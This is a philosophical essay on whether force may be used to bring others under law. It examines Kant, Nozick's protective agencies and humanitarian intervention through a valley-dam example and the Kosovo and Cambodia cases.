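Kant says that people who prefer to stay outside a legal order do one another no wrong by feuding, because none of them has a claim that the others must respect. But they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain in a condition where nobody's possessions are safe from violence. He argues in a note to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a neighbour in a state of nature injures me just by being near me, even if he has done nothing yet, because the lawlessness of his condition is a constant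 threat. He concludes that I may require him either to enter a common lawful condition with me or to move away.

Lo Re (2020), in *Publicly Committed to the Good*, describes a disagreement about whether this duty depends on people being badly disposed. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says individuals must seek a civil condition however well disposed and law-abiding they are. But according to a student's notes from his lectures on natural right, he said no such condition would be necessary if people were just. Ripstein thinks Kant later dropped the view recorded in the notes, and Lo Re leans towards Ripstein. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka base the duty on Kant's belief that human beings have a propensity to evil.

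If Ripstein is right, one household could apparently force a legislature on a valley that had lived peacefully by custom for a century, which is hard to accept. Kant's permission can be read more narrowly, because its wording applies to people with whom one has come into conflict about what belongs to whom. On that reading, the household could force its neighbors into a legal order if they were quarreling over a river, but not merely because it preferred written law.

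### Forcing B into court

Kant permits A to compel B only to enter a civil constitution that A must also enter.

Suppose A orders B to stop building the dam because A thinks a 10% risk is too high. A then substitutes its own will for B's, which is the problem the argument was meant to solve. Suppose instead that A demands that B submit the dam to a tribunal whose verdict will bind both households, under rules that will also cover any dam A builds. On Kant's view, B has no right to refuse this, and A may force B to come before the tribunal but may not dictate the verdict.

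This is the basis of the order-building condition, which permits force to found public law but not to impose the founder's own will. The passer-by who stops an attack is exempt because the right he protects exists without any public institutions. Good intentions are not enough, because the other households cannot live under A's intentions. The force must also leave a common order possible. If A burned B's barn with the family's winter food inside, it would be hard to imagine the two households sitting on a council together the next year. Kant applied the same thought to war, prohibiting assassination and other methods that would destroy the trust states will need if they are ever to form a league.

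The Kantian permission also ends at a different point from the permission to defend the people below. A may defend them as long as the danger lasts, whatever B says, but may force B towards a court only while B refuses to go. Once B agrees, A must stop forcing it, even though the tribunal may later approve the dam.

B could abuse this by agreeing to a tribunal and then building quickly before the tribunal rules. It seems fair to require B to pause work once it accepts a tribunal, since otherwise the verdict might come too late to matter. But a halt favours A, because B may lose a building season and the water it hoped to store. The halt would be fairer if it had a fixed end and also restricted A, for instance by forbidding A to divert the river or seize the quarry.

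### Missing governments and bad ones

Kant's reasons for forcing people into a state also count against forcing them out of one, and he held that a people can have no right to rebel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that any state embodies the united will of its people better than no state does, and that rebels who claim to judge the sovereign leave no common judge between the two sides. He allowed subjects to criticise the government in print and to disobey commands that conflict with what he calls "inner morality", a phrase he does not explain. If the valley had a council that tolerated dangerous dams, A could argue against its decisions but could not depose it to found a better one.

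Whether Kant's argument permits such force therefore depends on whether a state exists. When a government collapses, so that nobody can get a dispute heard or a verdict enforced, its former subjects are in the same position as the households in the valley. Kant's argument would then permit them to force one another back under law. It is harder to classify a regime that still has ministers and police but rules by terror. According to Lo Re, scholars of Kant distinguish a state's legitimacy from its justice. Power must meet some basic conditions to be legitimate, and where it does not, might makes right and people are in effect in a state of nature. On this view, the ban on revolution protects an unjust government only if it meets those conditions.

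The danger is that interveners will decide for themselves that a state has failed. Anyone who loses a case can call the court a sham. A should at least rely on evidence that does not depend on whether it likes the council's decisions, for example that nobody has managed to bring a case for a year, or that armed men ignore the verdicts and go unpunished. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because A would still be the one assessing the evidence.

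Kant also says that if a revolution succeeds, people owe the new regime the same obedience as they owed the old one. Whether people should obey a regime is thus a separate question from whether it was right to establish it by force. A conqueror's grandchildren may preside over honest courts that everyone ought to obey, although the conquest was a crime. Likewise, A cannot justify its use of force by pointing to the authority of the council it later set up. Kant's sympathy for the French Revolution is less of an exception than it seems. He thought the king had passed sovereignty to the people's representatives when he convened the Estates General, so in its early stages the Revolution did not overthrow a sovereign.

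He was less consistent about states that have no common government. He wrote that they may go to war to bring about a condition closer to a rightful one, which suggests that some states may force others into a union. But he expected states to refuse to give up their sovereignty, and he accepted as a substitute a voluntary league that they could leave at will.

### Colonists who claimed to bring law

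European colonists could use an argument that sounded a lot like Kant's. They had found people living without a state and proposed to bring them under law, by force if necessary.

Kant rejected this argument in the *Doctrine of Right*. He asked whether we may found colonies by force to bring a people into a rightful condition, when we have come near them only by our own choice. He thought this reasoning plainly wrong, because it would approve any means to a good end. In his view, newcomers may settle on land that shepherds or hunters depend on only by a contract with the inhabitants that does not exploit their ignorance. Kant also anticipated the objection that, if everyone had had such scruples about force, the whole earth might still be lawless. He replied that this excuses colonists no more than it excuses revolutionaries who say they will be unjust once so that justice can flourish afterwards.

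The defence of colonial force that Kant dismisses is close to his own case for forcing one's neighbours into a state, so he needs to show how the cases differ. First, the colonists could have stayed at home. The postulate of public right applies to people who cannot avoid one another, and a household that moves next door to B in order to quarrel with B cannot claim that the quarrel was unavoidable. Second, colonists used force to take land, whereas Kant permits it only to bring people into a shared legal order. If A ended up owning B's river, the others would have good reason to doubt that A had fought to establish such an order.

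The colonists may also have been wrong to think that there was no legal order to respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant at first accepted European colonial practices and the racial hierarchy behind them, but by the mid-1790s he was criticising those practices as violations of the rights of peoples who could govern themselves. An intervener who sees no familiar courts may have failed to recognise the institutions that people already use to settle their disputes.

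The requirement that contact be unavoidable becomes less useful as people's lives affect one another more. Kant wrote that a violation of right in one place was already felt everywhere. If every distant effect counted as unavoidable contact, anyone could claim the right to force anyone else into a common order. The dam is a clear case, because the people below cannot move the river and cannot move away without giving up their homes. A household two valleys away that merely disliked the example B was setting would have no such claim.

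### The founder's choice

Suppose A accepts all this and announces a valley council with power over dams, including A's own. A threatens to blockade B unless B takes its seat on the council.

B can object that A chose the council. Say the valley has 30 adults in five households, with 12 in A, 3 in B and 5 each in C, D and E, and each household always votes as a bloc. If each household has one vote, any three of the others can outvote A. If each adult has one vote, A needs only C, D or E as an ally to win, and the other four households can outvote A only if they all unite, by 18 votes to 12. Both systems are respectable and have a long history. But if A imposes one of them, A alone has decided by force how much power everyone will have. Kant's argument therefore seems to require the kind of unilateral imposition that he used it to condemn.

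Grotius and Pufendorf, two seventeenth-century natural law theorists, traced private property to an agreement to divide up the earth. Ripstein rejects even a hypothetical version of this agreement because no private person may force someone to do what she would agree to unless she actually has agreed. The objector can use the same premise against A, since B has not agreed to A's council.

One Kantian reply is that B has no right for A to violate. When Ripstein says that everyone must agree to common procedures, he means that nobody can object to being forced to accept them, because the objection would only assert a right to go on using force unilaterally. By contrast, someone who refuses a profitable contract has a right to say no. A also has no neutral alternative. Without a council, B's dam and A's blockade both rest on private judgement. A's founding act does too, but it could end the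 practice of acting on private judgement.

This is a good answer to someone who rejects every common procedure, but it doesn't answer B if B says it would gladly join a different council.

Kant's idea of an original contract helps a little with that complaint. The contract is a standard for laws, not a historical event. A law passes if a whole people could rationally consent to it, whatever they actually want. Hereditary privileges fail because those without them would have no reason to accept less than others have. A war tax that falls fairly on everyone can pass even if the citizens oppose the war, since the government may have good reasons they do not know about. A charter that gave A a permanent veto would fail, but voting by household and voting by head might both pass, and A would still choose between them. Ripstein himself says that showing why an omnilateral will is necessary does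 not explain how one is possible.

The objection has some force, and the best response is to narrow the permission. If B offers to join a different council that would also bind everyone, B is not refusing to live under law, so by Kant's own rule A loses its reason for using force against B. The two households would have to settle the design together, perhaps by letting C choose or by drawing lots. A could impose a council only if B turned down every fair method of choosing. Even then, A should decide as little as possible. The charter would need a way to hear disputes and a way for the members to change the rules, including the voting rule that A had picked.

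This makes the founder's choice smaller and easier to undo, but not omnilateral. Simmons would still reject it because he requires actual consent and denies that people have a general duty to join a state.

### Telling a founder from a ruler

Conquerors often claim to be bringing order, so the other households need evidence independent of A's claims about itself. The three defects suggest what to look for. A founder publishes general rules in advance and applies them to its own projects. If A's dam has a 4% chance of bursting and A sets the limit at 5%, the others should ask how A chose that limit. Someone A cannot dismiss must be able to hear complaints against A. The guards on the quarry road must act on the rules and the verdicts, and refuse orders from A that have no basis in either. Ripstein points out that obeying an executive that no law constrains may be prudent, but that its use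 of force is no different from any other unilateral choice.

Kant's own account of good government requires less than this in one respect. He calls a government republican if the people who enforce the laws are not the people who make them. A single ruler can make the laws, provided he does so from the standpoint of the whole people and others carry them out. Kant preferred elected representatives but did not insist on them. An intervener could exploit this by claiming to have adopted everyone's standpoint, but the claim would be worthless as evidence because a tyrant could make it too. Seats and votes for the other households give them a way to check whether it is true. Kant's publicity test is also relevant. It holds that a plan is wrong if announcing it would make it fail, and A could hardly announce a plan to keep control of the court.

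Probably the strongest evidence that a court is independent of A is that A loses cases and complies. Suppose an independent court would rule against A in half of its disputes, and a court that A controls would do so in only one in 20. If A loses a case and obeys the verdict, that result is ten times as likely under an independent court as under a controlled one (0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10). If A instead wins its first five cases, the chance of that result is about 3% under an independent court (0.5⁵) and about 77% under a controlled one (0.95⁵). A neighbour who at first thought the two kinds of court equally likely should then put the chance that the court is independent at about 4%.

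The figures are invented, and real cases would be harder to interpret. A might win often because it keeps the rules, so the neighbours should look mainly at cases that could have gone either way. A might also lose a case about a stray cow on purpose while making sure it wins every case about water. A defeat is much better evidence when A loses something it badly wanted than when it loses nothing.

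None of this evidence exists on the first day. A council needs months to meet, agree on rules and hear a case, and meanwhile A still has most of the weapons. If B's dam will be full before the council can sit, Kant's argument supports at most a temporary halt while the households set up a court. To justify tearing the dam down, A would have to rely on the right to defend the people below, or show that its own judgement about the risk deserves more weight than B's.

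## May the strongest party forbid what it judges too risky?

Robert Nozick thought that the strongest party may forbid some risky activities even though it has no more right to impose its judgement than anyone else has. On his account, every household in the valley may protect itself against dangerous conduct, but only A can enforce its prohibitions. A must then compensate anyone its prohibitions put at a disadvantage. Nozick makes this argument in the first part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he tries to show that a state could arise from Locke's state of nature without violating anyone's rights.

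### How one agency comes to dominate

Nozick starts from Locke's idea that everyone may enforce the law of nature. People who judge their own cases favour themselves, so they punish too harshly and start feuds that nobody can reliably end. For safety, they form groups in which everyone answers any member's call for help. But then everyone is always on call, and a paranoid member can drag the others into his quarrels. Some people therefore begin to sell protection, and their firms investigate complaints before acting on them.

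When two protection agencies disagree about a quarrel between their clients, Nozick thinks that one may win most of the resulting fights and take over the loser's customers. Or each may win near its own base, so that people move or switch agencies until the territories separate. If the agencies are evenly matched, they may tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court of appeal. In all these cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. Protection tends towards monopoly because its value, unlike a plough's, depends on how strong the other agencies are. Even the second-strongest agency may lose just when its client needs it.

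As Essential Scholars points out, people join these agencies voluntarily, so mergers between them violate nobody's rights. This argument doesn't cover an agency that wins by fighting. If it wins a battle over a case it judged wrongly, the losing agency's client has suffered an injustice, even if everyone later signs up with the winner freely. Nozick assumes that the agencies try in good faith to respect people's rights, but a strong agency acting in good faith can still be mistaken.

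Some anarchists deny that one agency has to dominate. The economist Murray Rothbard attacked Nozick's argument in a chapter called *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He thought that honest agencies could go on competing, and that trouble would start only if one of them tried to make itself a monopoly. Other critics add that agencies with a common court of appeal could still compete for customers, as telephone companies do. This dispute matters less in the valley, where A is already the strongest.

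### The right to resist a bad procedure

A dominant agency is not yet a state, because it protects only its clients and seems to let everyone else enforce their own rights. Nozick calls people who refuse to join any agency independents. Suppose E is an independent who reads tea leaves to find out who stole his sheep. He concludes that the thief is D, a client of the dominant agency A, and sets out to punish him.

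Nozick thinks D may resist. Everyone is entitled to information showing that a procedure about to be used on him is reliable and fair, and may defend himself until he gets it. D can ask A to do this for him. A may publish a list of the procedures it considers acceptable, and punish anyone who uses an unreliable one on its clients. But it may not punish people simply for using a procedure it has not approved in advance, because an agency has only the rights its clients transfer to it, and no individual has that right. If individuals did, a criminal could escape punishment by refusing to approve any procedure.

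If D really did steal the sheep, it is unclear what right of his E violates by punishing him on the evidence of tea leaves. Nozick suggests that E still acts wrongly. E knows that punishing D would violate D's rights unless D is guilty, so E may not punish him without first establishing his guilt from the best feasible position for finding out.

Everyone may stop people who punish in this way, including independents who think A's courts are unreliable. But A believes its courts are fair, and it will punish anyone who resists them, so only A can act on its view with impunity. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly because it rests on A's power, not on any exclusive right.

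Nozick treats the unreliable punisher as one example of a person who imposes risks on others, so his argument can also apply to building a dam, even though that is not a procedure of justice. If the people below the dam may stop B in self-defence, they may ask A to do it for them.

The argument lets A stop one reckless builder, but it may not give A the right to deal with a danger made up of several small ones. Suppose each of the five households wants to build a small pond. Any two ponds would be safe, but all five together would endanger the people downstream. According to Nozick, not even a dominant agency may choose which ponds can go ahead, because no individual had the right to choose. The households could agree to draw lots, but each would do better to stay out of the agreement and let the others hold back.

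### What A owes B

Nozick observes that an epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but that other people have good reason to keep him off the road. He thinks they may do so only if they compensate him. Under his principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky activity to make themselves safer must make up for the disadvantage this causes. In this case, they owe the epileptic the cost of his taxis minus what he saves on a car, petrol and repairs.

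Nozick measures disadvantage against people's normal situation, so a prohibition can leave someone worse off without disadvantaging him. A manufacturer who is forbidden to use a dangerous process loses some profit, but nobody owes him compensation if he can still make a living in the ways open to everyone else. You also owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you.

In the dam example, suppose a normal household spends 10 sacks of grain a year to water six fields, and each watered field yields 10 extra sacks. The household gains 60 − 10 = 50 sacks. B's dam would water ten fields for the same cost, so B would gain 100 − 10 = 90 sacks. If A forbids the dam, B can still water six fields by safer means, and what A owes B depends on how much those means cost.

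| B's cheapest safe source | Yearly cost | B's gain without compensation | A owes for the disadvantage | B's full loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long channel | 30 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Deep well | 14 | 46 | 4 | 44 |
| Shallow well | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

A has to bring B up to 50 sacks, the normal level, but not up to 90. If B can dig a shallow well, A owes nothing, although B still loses 40 sacks a year. A could also compensate B in kind, for instance by digging the channel itself.

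The calculation changes if B would have maintained the dam with its own labour, because B then saves time, not money it could spend on a channel. Nozick says the prohibitors must give a poor household enough to obtain the substitute, but owe nothing to a household that could buy it without being disadvantaged.

B might not deserve compensation at all. Running a dam that has a 10% chance of bursting and threatens 20 people seems closer to Russian roulette than to driving. But everyone needs water, and Nozick suggests that someone forbidden from an unusually dangerous occupation should perhaps receive compensation if he has no other way to earn a living. B's claim is therefore weak if it has a well, and stronger if the dam is its only source of water. It would be stronger still if the risk were one in 1,000.

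The people who become safer should help to pay. If B has only the channel, the 20 people below could cover the whole cost by giving one sack of grain each per year, which is little to give up to remove a 10% chance of death. If the risk were much smaller, they might prefer to keep their grain. Nozick welcomes this result, because people will not pay for a prohibition that benefits them less than it disadvantages those it restrains. But if the people below are poor, they may be unable to pay for safety that matters more to them than the water does to B.

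B may not hold out for a higher price. In an ordinary sale, both sides gain and can bargain over the benefits. People who pay B to stop endangering them end up no better off than if B did not exist, so Nozick thinks they owe B compensation at most. If B planned the dam only to be paid to stop, they would owe it nothing.

### A monopoly without authority

Ralf Bader's *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state* explains how A could be justified in all this without having authority over B. An order could bind B if B already had a general duty to obey A, which each order would activate, or if A had the power to create new duties for B. Bader argues that either would require B's consent, which B has not given. A may therefore enforce only duties that B has regardless of A's orders, and B owes A no obedience.

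Suppose A orders carts to keep to the left on the quarry road. Once most drivers do so, B has a good reason to keep left too, but only because B might otherwise hit someone. Bader doubts that reasons of this kind are always strong enough to justify coercion.

A de facto monopoly is also narrower than the monopoly states usually claim. The agency does not settle disputes between independents who are content to settle them their own way. It must also leave alone any independent known to use a fair and reliable procedure.

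But Bader concludes that if A's position depends only on its being the strongest, the story about customers and mergers is unnecessary. An agency that appeared from nowhere, with hardly any clients, could forbid the same things. Nozick tentatively suggests another basis for the agency's position. People may hold the right to punish jointly, so that the agency with the most clients has the best claim to exercise it. This would help A much less, since A has only 12 of the valley's 30 adults and would need others to join it.

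### Does strength decide who is right?

Critics object that might settles whose judgement prevails. Nozick denies that might makes right but concedes that "might does make enforced prohibitions". Bader replies that strength determines only which interpretation of fairness people have to live with, not whether a procedure is fair, and that the strongest party may enforce its interpretation only if that interpretation is reasonable.

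This answers the charge that A may forbid whatever it likes, but when reasonable views conflict, the strongest party's view still prevails. Suppose competent engineers estimate the risk of a burst at anywhere from 4% to 12%, and sensible people disagree about whether a 5% risk is acceptable. A may then stop the dam because it is the strongest household and judges the dam too risky. If B were the strongest and judged the dam safe enough, the dam would go up.

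A also has an interest in the answer. Nozick considers an agency that does not know whether an independent's procedure is reliable, and that delays his punishment of its client while it investigates. The agency owes him full compensation if the procedure proves reliable, and otherwise only compensation for the disadvantage. Suppose the same rule applies to the dam, A stops construction for a year to inspect it, and B's only alternative is the channel. A then owes B 60 sacks if the dam is sound and 20 if it is not. A decides which it is, and would owe 40 sacks less if it found the dam dangerous.

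Nozick would reply that A claims only a right to act correctly. If A gets it wrong, it violates B's rights, and B may resist. But B will lose, so the argument gives a standard for when A has done wrong but no one who can make A put it right. Nozick mentions that other agencies could unite against one that breaks the moral rules, or that people could refuse to deal with its clients. He doubts that a boycott would work well, because people may not know what the agency does and its customers may value the extra protection.

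### Can compensation replace independence?

The independents also lose the ability to enforce their own rights, so they cannot credibly threaten to punish A's clients and are exposed to abuse. Nozick thinks the cheapest way to compensate them is usually to protect them against those clients. The agency may charge for this protection, but must charge less to people who cannot afford the full fee. In Nozick's view, this makes the agency a minimal state, because it now protects everyone in its territory.

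Robert Holmes and Jeffrey Paul object that this compensation makes no sense. Either the agency has a right to stop the independents, in which case it owes them nothing, or it has no such right and should leave them alone. Nozick considers this dilemma and rejects it, because someone may have a right to forbid an activity only if he compensates those he stops. The epileptic's case makes this plausible. His neighbours have a good reason to stop him, but it seems unfair that he should bear the whole burden of their safety when he may never have harmed anyone.

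A harder problem, raised by David Miller, is that there is no agreed measure of how reliable a procedure must be, so an independent may reasonably think his own is better than the agency's. If the agency forbids his procedure and offers him its courts instead, he gets what he considers an inferior substitute. The courts may protect his sheep, but he also wanted to decide for himself whether someone had wronged him.

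Nozick can reply that nobody is entitled to that kind of independence when it puts other people at risk. E may use tea leaves to decide what to plant, but not whom to punish. This reply is convincing when the procedure really is bad. But when the procedure is as good as A's, the independent had a right to use it, and on Nozick's own principles A should not have stopped him. The compensation is therefore fair only if A's judgement is correct, so it cannot make up for A's mistakes about which procedures are bad.

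Nozick's wider theory makes the problem worse. He rejects a rule allowing people to infringe others' rights whenever they pay full compensation, partly because it would let them use others without their consent. His principle avoids this objection if it covers only activities that people have no right to carry on regardless of the danger. If A extends the principle to a safe dam, A is paying to override B's refusal.

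### Distrust on both sides

Independents have as much reason to distrust the agency as it has to distrust them. Nozick himself expects the agency to consider most other people's procedures unreliable, even when they are the same as its own. An independent who loses a case in the agency's court could call its procedure unreliable, just as the agency does his.

Nozick asks whether the right of self-defence would also let independents stop the agency from forming. He imagines two people who face the same choice. Each can join a protective association and try to keep the other from joining one, or stay out and leave the other free to join. If only one joins, he gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both join, each gets 5. If neither joins, each gets x.

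Each person does better by joining, whatever the other does, as long as x is below 10. If x is 7, both join and get 5, although both would have got 7 by staying out. People can therefore join protective agencies rationally and voluntarily and still be worse off than if nobody had joined.

Perhaps the best reply is that joining an agency need not endanger anyone. The agency's power becomes dangerous if its members decide to abuse it, whereas B's dam could burst however good B's intentions are. This difference is a reason to forbid the dam but not the agency. By the same reasoning, A could not justifiably forbid C and D to form their own agency merely because they might one day become stronger than A.

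The reply works less well once the agency starts to operate, because an honest court can also convict the innocent. The independents then have the same right as A's clients to resist an unreliable procedure. Nozick grants them this right, but under his argument they have no way to exercise it.

### Nozick and Kant

Kant would say that A is still imposing a unilateral will, however careful it is and however much compensation it pays. Nozick, unlike Kant, does not require A to build a legal order that binds A as well as B. He lets A keep acting on its own judgement, provided that it forbids only what is dangerous and compensates people for the disadvantages the prohibition causes them. Nozick describes agencies that accept a common court, but they do so because neither can defeat the other. A, being stronger than B, has no such reason to share a court with it.

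In one respect, Nozick gives B more protection than Kant does. If B uses a procedure that is known to be fair, Nozick holds that A may not forbid it, even if B never joins a common legal order. Kant would still require B to join one. Nozick also requires A to compensate B for the disadvantage that a justified ban causes, which Kant's argument does not.

Bader thinks that Kant's state has a de facto monopoly too, since only it can enforce the law effectively. Kant and Nozick differ on what A must do with its strength. If B offers to let an impartial tribunal decide about the dam, Kant's A must accept, while Nozick's A may refuse if it reasonably considers the tribunal unreliable. Nozick's A also never has to give up its power. Its customers may leave for another agency, but A has a large advantage in keeping them, because no weaker agency can promise to protect them against A.

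## May states intervene by force without authorisation?

States have no common government, but unlike the households in the valley, they have the United Nations Security Council. The UN Charter forbids a state to use force against another unless it is defending itself or an ally, or the Council has authorised the force. Any one of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. It is as if the households had agreed that A could act against the dam only with a council's permission, and one of B's friends could veto it.

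Most arguments about using force without Security Council authorisation concern humanitarian intervention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* quotes J. L. Holzgrefe, who defines it as the use or threat of force by states across a border to prevent or end widespread and grave violations of basic human rights. The victims are not the intervening states' own citizens, and the state where they live has not given permission.

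### What the requirement was for

Just war theory, the tradition concerned with when and how people may fight wars, has long held that only a legitimate authority may start one. In New Advent's *Question 40. War*, Aquinas makes the authority of a sovereign the first of three conditions for a just war, followed by a just cause and a right intention. He says a private person may not summon the people to fight, because he can take his grievance to his superior's court. Rulers are responsible for the common good, and may defend it against foreign enemies as they do against criminals.

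The first of these reasons depends on there being a court. A sovereign is permitted to go to war partly because he has no superior to appeal to, and a private person in a lawless valley has none either.

*Just war and the question of authority* (Braun, 2018) reports that medieval church lawyers reserved war for rulers who had no superior. They wanted to stop knights, nobles and churchmen from fighting private wars, which had led to widespread banditry. Everyone could still act in self-defence. Pope Innocent IV wrote that anyone may fight back on the spot, and he called this defence rather than war.

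The requirement of rightful authority did not rule out humanitarian intervention, because medieval rulers did not have inviolable borders. Aquinas cites a psalm that tells those in authority to rescue the poor from sinners, and a prince could remove a tyrant in a neighbouring country. By this standard, a modern state has the authority to intervene even without the Security Council's permission.

Many recent philosophers reject the requirement of legitimate authority altogether. In *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, a survey of the debate, Parry (2017) calls them reductivists because they hold that killing in war needs the same justification as killing anywhere else. Either the person killed must be liable to be killed, or the death must be the lesser evil. If every harm in a war passes one of these tests, the war is permissible, whoever does the fighting. Cécile Fabre concludes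 that even individuals and disorganised groups can have the right to go to war.

Fabre starts from the cosmopolitan view that states have rights only to the extent that they serve individuals' fundamental interests. But one can reject the requirement without being a cosmopolitan. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book, *Cosmopolitan War*, points out that McMahan, who is not a cosmopolitan, offers many of the same justifications. Reductivists also accept that a state's size and organisation matter indirectly, since an army is more likely to succeed than a lone gunman.

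Braun objects that anyone can believe his cause is just, as Osama bin Laden apparently did. If only sovereigns may make war, we can dismiss bin Laden's claim without examining his reasons. This is a good argument for a law against private war, but an act that breaks such a law is not necessarily wrong. A rule based on a person's office rather than his cause also doesn't exclude heads of government, some of whom have been among the worst killers.

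### Whose permission counts

Parry has a better defence of the requirement, which starts from the idea that one may not defend people who validly refuse help. If that is true of a single victim, perhaps an army needs the permission of the people it fights for. Fighting without it would then be wrong, even if everyone the army killed was liable.

It is hard to decide whose permission counts. In 1999, about 2 million of Yugoslavia's more than 10 million people lived in Kosovo, and about nine in ten people there were ethnic Albanians. A vote of all Yugoslavs would surely have rejected NATO's bombing, while a vote in Kosovo would probably have approved it. Parry thinks wrongdoers should have no say in whether others stop their crimes, which excludes some Serbs but not all. Bystanders also have a claim to a say if bombs or refugees may reach them. So do the taxpayers who fund the war, unless they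 have a duty to contribute.

Even within the right group, majority rule may be the wrong test. Parry imagines kidnappers torturing ten members of a religious group. Eight are pacifists who refuse to be rescued by force, but the other two want to be. He thinks a passing sniper may shoot the kidnappers, because the eight have no right to decide for the two. But if one willing victim is enough, almost any war will meet the requirement.

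Parry suggests that war differs from this case in ways that could make wider consent necessary. Armies often defend collective goods such as self-government, which a group can reasonably decide about together. Armies also endanger the people they mean to help. If most of those people reject the help, it is harder to justify harming bystanders for their sake.

In *Authorization and The Morality of War*, Lazar treats authorisation as something to weigh, not as a strict condition. A lack of authorisation from the community on whose behalf a war is fought counts morally against the war, while having it lets the fighters also act on reasons that belong to the community's members. In his entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that a government at war uses its people's resources and name, and exposes them to moral and practical risks. He adds that it may defend their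 interest in governing themselves only if they authorise it, since otherwise it would act against that interest.

Suppose a war would avert 1,000 units of harm and inflict 800. If the lack of authorisation counts for another 300 against the war, the war is disproportionate, because 800 + 300 = 1,100. If the community authorises the war, that 300 disappears, and the community's political interests may count in the war's favour. If they are worth 200, the benefits rise to 1,200 against 800 units of harm. But if the war would avert a million units of harm, authorisation makes little difference. Lazar's account fits the view that a lack of authorisation can decide a close case but should not stop anyone from ending a genocide.

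Authorisation from one's own community is also different from a mandate from the Security Council. NATO had no such mandate for its air strikes on Yugoslavia, and its members' legislatures were not united either. The US Senate voted for the strikes, but the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213.

Parry also discusses a second, more permissive version of the requirement, on which soldiers may do more when they fight for a legitimate authority. He draws on Joseph Raz, who thought that a person is under another's authority if he would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying than by deciding for himself. Suppose a pilot picks lawful targets 80% of the time on his own judgement, but 95% if he obeys orders. He should generally obey, even though some orders will be mistaken, but he must refuse any that are clearly wrong.

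Parry admits that many states would fail this test for much of what they do in war. If Raz is right, though, an intervener might gain some authority over the people it coerces. If B judges dams badly and A judges them well, B might do better by obeying A. Raz excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Simmons would reject the argument altogether, since B has not consented.

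### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which was part of Yugoslavia. In 1989, Serbia took away most of Kosovo's autonomy. By 1998, Yugoslav forces were fighting an Albanian guerrilla army and driving villagers from their homes. That September, the Security Council said more than 230,000 people had been displaced and demanded a ceasefire. It did not authorise force, which Russia and China opposed. Talks at Rambouillet in France failed in March 1999, when Yugoslavia refused to let NATO troops into Kosovo. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March and continued for 78 days.

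NATO governments said they were preventing a humanitarian catastrophe, though they also mentioned the stability of the region and the alliance's credibility. *Kosovo a good or bad war* lists five objectives that NATO called non-negotiable. Yugoslav soldiers and police had to stop killing people in Kosovo and leave the province, and a NATO-led international force had to move in. Every refugee had to be able to go home, and Kosovo's political future had to be settled.

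Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn it and demand that it stop. Twelve of the fifteen members voted against this. The vote showed that NATO had support from states outside the alliance, but rejecting Russia's proposal did not authorise the bombing.

Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. They included Albanian refugees in a convoy that pilots mistook for a military one, and 16 people at Serbia's state television station. NATO lost nobody in combat, partly because its aircraft flew high for much of the campaign. During the bombing, Yugoslav forces killed thousands of people and drove more than 800,000 out of Kosovo.

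The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a group of experts chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham, reported in 2000. It concluded that NATO's intervention was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the intervention freed most people in Kosovo from a long period of oppression. By "legitimate" it meant morally justified. In Simmons's sense of the word, NATO had no legitimacy in Kosovo, since nobody there owed it obedience.

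The Commission estimated that about 10,000 people died in Kosovo during the bombing, most of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. It denied that the bombing had provoked these attacks, but said the bombing had created conditions that made them feasible. An article in the New Humanist criticises the air strikes more strongly, arguing that their effect on the Kosovo Albanians was predictable.

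This makes it hard to show that the bombing was proportionate. Suppose we give each civilian NATO killed five times the weight of a death it prevented, as with the child near the dam. The bombing then had to prevent at least 500 × 5 = 2,500 deaths for the lives saved to justify it on their own. But most of the killing happened during the bombing, and some of it might not have happened otherwise. NATO's defenders must argue that Yugoslav forces would have killed thousands anyway, perhaps over several years, or that ending the oppression and letting the refugees return was worth a great deal in itself. The first claim is not absurd, since Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The second is plausible because most refugees went home within months, although well over 100,000 Serbs and Roma then fled Kosovo.

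It is also doubtful that NATO had exhausted diplomacy. The Rambouillet text would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia. The settlement that ended the war put the troops under a UN mandate and confined them to Kosovo. Critics think NATO should have offered these terms in March. NATO's defenders reply that Yugoslavia accepted them only because of the bombing. That may be true, but NATO would have a stronger case if it had offered them before the bombing.

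### Cambodia, 1978–1989

Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia stopped far more killing than NATO could claim to have. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took power in April 1975. Under its rule, about 1.7 million of Cambodia's about 8 million people died of execution, hunger, disease and overwork. It also raided Vietnamese villages and killed more than 3,000 people at Ba Chuc in April 1978. Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and took the capital, Phnom Penh, on 7 January 1979.

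The 1.7 million deaths over those 45 months average about 38,000 a month. The real rate varied, and some of the deaths came from a famine that the invasion could not end at once. Even so, a state that waited half a year for sanctions to work before intervening would have accepted a very large number of deaths.

Vietnam said that it was defending itself along the border and that Cambodian rebels had overthrown Pol Pot. It did not claim to be rescuing anyone from mass murder. This counts against Vietnam if motives are essential, but Lazar doubts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that right intention matters much. If the invasion saved a Cambodian from execution, the soldiers' other motives would hardly have wronged that person. Vietnam's motives did give others grounds to worry about what it would do next.

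Thirteen Security Council members voted for a resolution calling on foreign forces to leave, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. This veto protected the intervener, whereas the threat of a veto over Kosovo protected the government that NATO wanted to stop. The UN General Assembly let the ousted Khmer Rouge government keep Cambodia's seat. If the requirement of authority means that outsiders need the permission of a country's recognised government, they would have needed Pol Pot's permission to rescue Cambodians from him.

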